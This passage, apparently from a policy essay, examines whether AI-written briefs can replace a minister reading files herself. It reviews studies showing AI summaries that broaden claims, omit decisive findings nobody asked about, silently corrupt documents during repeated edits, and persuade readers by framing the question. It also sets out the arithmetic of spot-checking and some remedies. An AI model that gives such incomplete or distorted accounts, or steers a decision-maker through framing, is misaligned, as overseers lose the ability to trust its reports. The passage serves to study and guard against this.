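More time to check does not seem to be enough by itself. In Ming's pilot, the people who used AI to check their work did worst. They presumably had as much time as their team-mates, but they looked for agreement. In the stock analysts' case, if haste had left too little time for checking, the loss should have been greater in the reports published fastest, but it was not.

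The case that extra analysis does harm rests mainly on one observational study of an early tool, and the mechanism behind the harm is unexplained. That is enough evidence to make a ministry wary of sending busy officials longer files, but it is not evidence against giving them a good forecast or using computing power where nobody has to read the output.

### An experiment on officials

Researchers could settle much of this by varying how much AI analysis officials receive and how busy they are. They would need questions that have answers, which most policy questions do not. They could use policy trials whose results are complete but not yet public. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) tested AI models on similar material, using papers that first appeared in 2026 so that the models could not have learned the results in training. Vivalt concluded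 that AI forecasts can usefully inform policymakers' initial assumptions. Questions about such trials concern what an intervention causes, as does the minister's question when she considers blocking a release.

Each official would predict the results of six trials on one day, with half an hour for each, and six more on another day, with five minutes for each. A third of the officials would get a one-page brief on each trial. Another third would get the same page and twelve pages of further AI analysis, including sources that disagree. The rest would get those twelve pages too, but with the findings ranked and the disagreements explained at the top. Twelve pages take about 24 minutes to read at a company director's pace, so officials could finish them in half an hour but not in five minutes. Officials should be free to ignore the extra pages, as they would be at work, and the researchers should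 record how long each official spends on them.

If extra analysis only stops helping, the officials with twelve more pages should do no worse than the others on the hurried day. If it overloads them, they should do worse on the hurried day but not on the unhurried one. If the ranked version removes the loss, the problem is how the analysis is delivered, and better design can fix it. If the extra pages do not help even on the unhurried day, just as extra material apparently did not help the less busy stock analysts, they are not worth reading even for an official with plenty of time.

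To detect a difference between the two days as large as the analysts' loss of 0.157 standard deviations, the researchers would need about 1,270 predictions for each of the six combinations of brief and day, or roughly 7,600 in all. If each official makes twelve predictions, and one official's errors on different trials are independent, that requires about 640 officials. This is feasible, since more officials than that did much the same task in the Brazilian experiment.

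## What is lost when someone else does the reading?

If long files make busy officials' work worse, the minister's staff could send her one page and have AI systems read the rest. This helps only if the page keeps everything in the file that should change her decision, and if she can confirm this in less time than it would take to read the file. Researchers have measured several ways in which AI systems lose or alter what they read. Most of the models they tested now have successors that make some of these mistakes less often.

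### Claims that grow in the summary

Scientific papers are a good test of summarizing because researchers usually limit their claims with some care. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) had ten AI models write 4,900 summaries of abstracts and articles from leading science and medical journals, then looked for changes that made a finding broader than the original. A summary may drop the numbers and describe a whole group, as in "parental warmth is protective". It may put a result in the present tense, so that a drug that reduced pain in one trial becomes a drug that reduces pain. It may also turn a result into advice to doctors.

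Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained at least one claim of these kinds. When ChatGPT-4o summarised them, 65 of its summaries did, and the number rose to 80 when the researchers told it to avoid inaccuracies. The odds of a broad claim were also 4.85 times as high in AI summaries of full articles as in summaries that experts had written for doctors. The paper's abstract describes this as nearly five times more likely, but an odds ratio exaggerates the difference in likelihood when the outcome is common. If 40 per cent of the experts' summaries had a broad claim, the same ratio would put the AI summaries at 76 per cent.

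A broader claim can still be true, and Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the evidence supported it. But if the minister's agency finds a weakness in two of the hospitals it tested, and the brief says that hospitals have the weakness, she will think the risk is higher than the agency does.

The models in this study date from 2023 to early 2025, and the newer ones tended to do worse than the older ones. Llama 3.3 added broad claims in about 70 per cent of cases, while the Claude models did so in at most 20 per cent. Setting a model's randomness to zero cut the odds of a broad claim by 76 per cent.

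Governments have tried AI on something closer to the minister's folder, the responses that people send to public consultations. Early in 2024, Australia's corporate regulator had Llama 2 and its own staff summarise the same five submissions to a parliamentary inquiry. Assessors who did not know AI was involved gave the staff 81 per cent of the available points and the model 47 per cent. Some thought that summaries like the model's could create more work, because someone would have to check them against the originals. Llama 2 was already an old model by then. In May 2025 the British government reported a much better result for its tool Consult, which sorted more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures into themes, much as officials did. But the government was judging its own tool, and sorting by theme is easier than summarising. A correct list of the most common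 themes can still leave out a fact that only one respondent, perhaps a hospital engineer, knew.

### Answers about the news

An assistant that answers questions about current events has to choose what to read as well as summarise it. The European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), made with the BBC, reports a test in which 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Journalists rated 2,709 answers and found a significant problem in 45 per cent of them. Of all the answers, 31 per cent had significant problems with sources, such as a link that did not support the claim beside it, and 20 per cent had significant inaccuracies. Gemini had significant problems in 76 per cent of its answers, compared with 30 to 37 per cent for the other assistants.

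Answers to harder questions had significant problems much more often. Excluding problems with sources, 48 per cent of answers on whether President Trump was starting a trade war had a significant problem, compared with 9 per cent of those on how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The minister's questions are more like the one about the trade war.

Broadcasters compete with these assistants for readers. Their journalists did not rate any human answers by the same standard, so there is no human figure to compare with the 45 per cent. The assistants were also improving. Among the answers that the BBC rated, 37 per cent had a significant problem, down from 51 per cent in its earlier study.

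Tests of newer models in 2026 had mixed results. In May the start-up Forum AI reported that nearly 36 per cent of answers about elections from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok contained a factual error, according to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*. Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model, and it has an interest in showing that the big companies need outside graders. Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, reports that in a test by the American broadcaster NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard, chatbots mostly rebutted false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, and did so better than search engines. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse.

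The British fact-checking charity Full Fact put 22 questions to five leading chatbots every day for ten weeks from mid-July. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that many answers were reliable and that none repeated the main falsehoods that circulate on sensitive subjects. The recurring faults were outdated facts and missing caveats. Several chatbots presented a rule that applies in one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere, a fault similar to the broad claims in the science summaries of a year or two before.

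TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* reports that Gemini wrongly answered 12,210 when asked how many migrants had arrived by small boat in the first half of 2026. It had subtracted the 2,316 arrivals in July from the 14,526 up to 1 August. The subtraction is right, but the result still includes arrivals on 1 August. An official who saw 12,210 in a brief would have no reason to doubt it.

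### The finding nobody asked about

A summary can be accurate in every sentence and still leave out the fact that should have decided the question. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, tested this with 64 invented descriptions of chest scans. Each mentioned a small lung growth, which the user asked about, and a life-threatening condition that the user did not ask about, such as a collapsed lung under pressure.

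When Shin asked for all significant findings, the four models reported the dangerous one almost every time. When he asked for a detailed work-up of the growth, the rate fell to 8 per cent for GPT-4o, 9 per cent for GPT-4o mini, 48 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 53 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5. When he told them to report only the growth, none mentioned the dangerous finding.

It is fair to say that the models did what he told them under the strictest instruction, but nobody who asks for a detailed work-up means to exclude an emergency. People make the same mistake. Shin cites a study in which eleven of twelve eye specialists missed signs of iron poisoning because they had been asked whether the patient had a melanoma.

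Stronger models did not reliably do better. GPT-5 never reported the dangerous finding when Shin asked about the growth, although only nine of its answers to the ordinary request were usable. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported it in at most 9 per cent of cases. Claude Opus 4.8 reported it in 83 to 96 per cent, even when Shin forbade it to mention anything except the growth. The developer seems to matter more than the size of the model. Shin worked alone, built the scenarios from templates and used AI judges to score the answers, so the exact rates may not carry over to other fields.

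Shin's results on length are directly relevant to the one-page brief. The models' answers averaged 1,770 characters when he asked an open question and 189 when he asked a single narrow one, and the short answers omitted the most. When he added more questions about the growth, the answers grew longer and the Claude models mentioned the danger again, but GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did not.

Suppose the minister asks how likely an attack on hospitals is if she allows the model's release. A customs officer reports in the file that a copy of the model has already left the country. A page on the probability of an attack could leave this out because it does not answer her question. But with a copy already abroad, blocking the release may no longer prevent anything.

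### Documents that change on the way

People who delegate often let the AI system rewrite documents as well as read them. A brief might go from the agency to the minister's staff, then to the lawyers and back, with an AI system revising it in each office. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured how such editing affects documents. They gave 19 models real documents from 52 fields, asked for a change, and then asked for the change to be undone, which should restore the original. One task was to split an organisation's accounts into separate files by type of expense and then merge them again.

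After ten such pairs of edits, Gemini 3.1 Pro had preserved 81 per cent of the content, Claude Opus 4.6 73 per cent and GPT 5.4 72 per cent. The average across all the models was about half. About four fifths of the damage came from sudden failures, single rounds that destroyed at least a tenth of the score. Gemini had at least one such failure in 38 per cent of its runs. The weaker models mainly deleted content, while the stronger ones mainly left it in place but made it wrong, which is harder for a reader to spot.

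Most documents are not edited twenty times without anyone checking them. After four edits, the best three models had preserved 89 to 94 per cent of the content. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, by the same team, calls the benchmark a stress test and points out that commercial systems can reduce such losses by checking their own work. Models are also improving quickly. OpenAI's score rose from 14.7 per cent with GPT-4o to 71.5 per cent with GPT 5.4, released 16 months later.

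*The Last Mile Is the File* (2026), a September 2026 test of three newer office tools, suggests that the problem remains for difficult edits. OpenAI's Codex passed strict checks on 42 of 50 easy tasks and 34 of 50 medium ones, but none of the three tools passed any of the hard ones. A strict failure can be minor, since Codex averaged 96 points out of 100 on easy spreadsheets while passing only 12 of 20.

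A ministry can avoid most of this danger by never letting an AI system overwrite an agency's original report. If every brief is a separate document that links to the original, a mistake in one brief does not carry over into the next.

### Readers who take the page on trust

These errors would matter less if readers noticed them. Shin cites an experiment in which doctors read chest X-rays with advice that was sometimes wrong. Those who got inaccurate advice did roughly 40 per cent worse than those who got accurate advice, whether the advice was labelled as coming from an AI system or a colleague. The experiment shows that trained people find it hard to set aside a wrong answer, whether they believe it came from a machine or a person.

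The EBU cites a survey in which just over a third of British adults, and nearly half of those under 35, said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately. An answer's appearance is little help in deciding what to check. In Forum AI's test, the answers that looked most professional and had the strongest-looking citations were the most likely to contain errors. Refusals could once have warned a reader that a question was too hard, but the assistants refused only 0.5 per cent of questions in the broadcasters' study, down from 3 per cent in the BBC's earlier round.

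An adviser may also persuade the reader. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), by Hackenburg and colleagues, compared AI with 56 debaters who had each reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the policy positions they expected to argue best, and the researchers paid them for about eight hours of preparation. The debaters changed people's views by 8.3 percentage points compared with a control group, and AI changed them by 4.6 points more (95 per cent confidence interval 3.1 to 6.1).

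The result comes from written conversations about policy, whereas in a minister's office the company, the agency and the ally also have their say. Persuasiveness is no fault in an adviser who is right, but it is a risk when the adviser also frames the question. An adviser could ask whether the risk of an attack is high enough to justify blocking the release. At 2.4 per cent the answer is no, because a block is worthwhile only above 4 per cent. If the adviser instead asked whether a month's delay is worth $4 million, the answer would be yes, because a delay is worthwhile above about 0.4 per cent. A minister who hears only the first question will allow the release, and checking every claim would not reveal what went wrong, because both answers use the same true figures. If she feels uneasy and argues, she may be talked out of her doubts, because the adviser can out-argue a champion debater.

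### What checking costs

Suppose a share p of the claims in a report is wrong, and the minister checks n of them at random. The chance that she finds at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 5 per cent of the claims are wrong, a reader who checks 20 of them has a 64 per cent chance of finding an error, and she needs to check 59 for a 95 per cent chance. If only 1 per cent are wrong, she needs to check 299. The number needed for a 95 per cent chance is roughly 3 divided by the proportion of claims that are wrong.

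If it takes five minutes to open a source, find the passage and compare it with the claim, 59 checks take almost five of her six hours. If all 59 claims are right, she can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 5 per cent of the claims in the report are wrong. If one is wrong, she knows the report has errors but not where any others are. If 50 of a report's 1,000 claims are wrong, 20 checks will find one of them on average.

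Checking a brief can use up the time it saved. The one-page brief saved the minister 78 minutes compared with the 40-page folder. At five minutes each, 15 checks use nearly all of that, and they give her only a 54 per cent chance of finding an error when 5 per cent of the claims are wrong. Checking all 20 claims on the page would take 100 minutes, longer than reading the folder.

She can do much better by checking the claims that could change her decision. The 2.4 per cent in her brief rests on a base probability of 2 per cent, a weakness that doubles the odds and monitoring that multiplies them by 0.6. If the monitoring were useless, the probability would be 3.9 per cent, still just below the threshold for a block. If the base probability were 3.4 per cent instead of 2, the result would reach the threshold. So the base probability is the figure to check most carefully, and all three checks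 take a quarter of an hour. This is a strong argument for a page with its reasoning in layers, since she couldn't pick out the three claims from the final number alone.

Random checks are unlikely to find a rare but decisive mistake. If one claim among 1,000 is wrong and decisive, checking 20 gives her a 2 per cent chance of finding it. No number of these checks can reveal an omission, because she draws them from what the report contains. To find one, she would have to sample the sources. If the decisive fact is on one of the 60,000 pages that the AI systems read, reading 100 random pages would take her three hours and twenty minutes and give her a 1 in 600 chance of seeing it.

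The formula also assumes that errors are scattered evenly, but in the tests by Laban and colleagues most of the damage came from a few rounds that each spoiled a large part of the document. If one brief in twenty is badly corrupted and the rest are fine, twenty checks on a single brief will probably find nothing, because there is only a 5 per cent chance that it is a bad one. Checking 20 briefs once each takes the same effort and has a 64 per cent chance of hitting a bad one.

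### Remedies, and who spends the time

Several remedies could make checking cheaper, and they differ in how much of the leader's own time they take.

| Remedy | Leader's time | What it may catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track record on resolved forecasts | None | Forecasts that are wrong on average | Omissions and events without precedent |
| A second AI system that reads the file and asks what the brief left out | About a minute for each alert | Facts in the file but not in the brief | Facts that are not in the file |
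| An adviser from another developer | About two minutes for a second page | One developer's slips and slants | Mistakes that both systems share |
| Opposing briefs | Two pages and the work of weighing them | Facts that one side would rather hide | Options that neither side defends |
| Sources that can be opened | About five minutes for each one | Claims that the source does not support | Anything missing from the page |
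| An official who reads the original | None | Omissions and distortions | Whatever is in files too long to read |

Shin also tested an easy remedy for omissions. He gave each narrow report by GPT-4o mini, together with the original description of the scan, to a second model and asked it to flag any critical finding that the report had left out. It caught the omission in all 24 cases, though a reviewer that misses about one omission in ten could have done as well by chance. On 24 scans with nothing dangerous to find, it raised three false alerts. At that rate, ten briefs a week would produce about one false alert, which the minister could dismiss in a minute. Even more simply, her staff could end every request by asking what else in the papers she ought to know.

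The second system has to read the file itself. Hill warns that assumptions, uncertainty and dissent can fade as advice passes through an organisation, and that a machine may then evaluate a version that has already lost its important qualifications. A reviewer that read only the brief could correctly tell the minister that the text was clear and consistent, without detecting that those qualifications were missing.

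Using advisers from different developers works when their faults differ. If the minister's staff had put Shin's question to both GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, Claude's answer would usually have exposed the omission in GPT-5's. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro would usually both have left it out, and their agreement would have been falsely reassuring. In a separate trial by Full Fact, most of the models tested identified an AI-generated picture of a damaged aircraft window as real. Software can compare the answers and show the minister only the differences, so she need not spend time comparing them herself.

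Opposing briefs take more of her attention. She can read two pages in four minutes, but she also has to decide which is right, and that is the work she was trying to avoid. In return, each side has a reason to look for whatever the other has left out. If neither the case for blocking the release nor the case for allowing it depends on hospitals being able to repair the weakness in a week, both briefs will probably leave that out. The briefs can also mislead her if one side argues better. A company with a stronger AI system than the ministry's would have an advantage unrelated to the merits of its case, so the ministry should have the same system write both briefs, at the same length.

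A track record takes none of the leader's time and improves with every forecast that resolves, but it may need a great many of them. Suppose her adviser puts certain events at 2.4 per cent, and she would allow the release at that rate but block it at 4 per cent. By the usual statistical standards, she would need about 840 resolved forecasts of that kind to tell which rate is right. An AI system can produce them in a day, but the events still take time to happen. A record on forecasts is also weak evidence of how well the same system summarises a file, for which tests like Full Fact's daily questions are a better guide.

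Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to sources. That need not matter for a published analysis, because a few careful readers can find the mistakes for everyone. A confidential brief has no such readers, so the ministry has to assign somebody to open the sources behind the decisive claims.

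Human staff can do that without using any of the minister's hours, although their hours also count in Simon's test. For an official, 59 checks take most of a working day. Officials are prone to the same over-reliance as the doctors, and when there is too much to check they may approve work without comment, as the programmers did with AI-written code. It would probably help if the official read the original before seeing the brief, wrote down the five things the minister most needed to know, and then compared that list with the brief. This takes about an hour and a half for a 40-page folder, and it can reveal an omission that no check of the brief would find. It does not work for 60,000 pages, which only other AI systems can read.

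### Testing with known facts

The main question is still open because nobody has compared an AI brief with what a hurried minister would have learned from the same file on her own. An auditor could do so using files from past decisions in which an inquiry later established the fact that mattered. The files must not be public, so that the AI system could not have learned the outcome in training. The system and officials would each write a brief from every file, and the auditor would count how often each included the decisive fact. Counting works for omissions too, because the auditor knows what each brief should contain. If the fact appears in 59 of the system's 59 briefs, the ministry can be 95 per cent confident that the system omits such facts less than 5 per cent of the time.

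How good the system has to be depends on how busy the minister is. If she has ten decisions to make in six hours, she has 36 minutes for each and can read 18 pages of a 40-page folder. If the decisive fact is equally likely to be on any page, she finds it 45 per cent of the time. A brief that includes it more often than that is better than her own reading, even if it omits the fact in a third of cases. If she has only one decision, she can read the whole folder in 80 minutes, and the same brief would be worse than reading it herself. Officials' briefs would be harder to beat than her own reading. If AI briefs reviewed by a second system included the fact as often as the officials' did, the ministry would have little reason, as far as accuracy goes, to keep people reading. If they omitted it much more often, the staff should go on reading whatever a person can read, and use AI for the files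 that nobody would have opened.
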